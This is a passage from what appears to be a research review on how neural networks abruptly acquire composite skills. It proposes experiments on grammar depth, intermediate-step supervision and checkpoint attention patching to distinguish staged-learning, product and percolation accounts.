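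Changing the number of levels or rules distinguishes the mechanisms much better, because their formulas predict very different effects. In a random grammar with eight rules per symbol, adding a fourth level multiplies the data needed by eight, but adding a fourth component in Okawa and colleagues' formula delays the 50% point by only 16%. Doubling the number of rules per symbol in a three-level grammar also multiplies the data needed by eight, while doubling the number of properties in the percolation model raises the threshold by 41%. Comparison with a shallow network can be equally informative, since only staged learning predicts a large gap. But the shallow network has to be able to represent the skill at that size, or its failure may reflect a lack of capacity.

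Several accounts predict that supplying an intermediate step during training will bring the onset forward, so telling them apart requires looking at the size and pattern of the change. Under staged learning, supplying one component should make the others easier to learn, whereas under the product account their learning curves should stay the same. Researchers can also supply the correct intermediate result only at test time, while the model is still on the plateau. Under the product account, if three independent skills each work 60% of the time, the composite succeeds 22% of the time, and supplying one of the results raises this to 36% at once. Under staged learning, the network hasn't yet learned the next step, so accuracy should stay near chance until it has trained with the supplied results. This comparison works only if the model can use a result supplied from outside. Baherwani and colleagues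 avoid part of this problem by inserting attention patterns from a later checkpoint directly into an earlier one.
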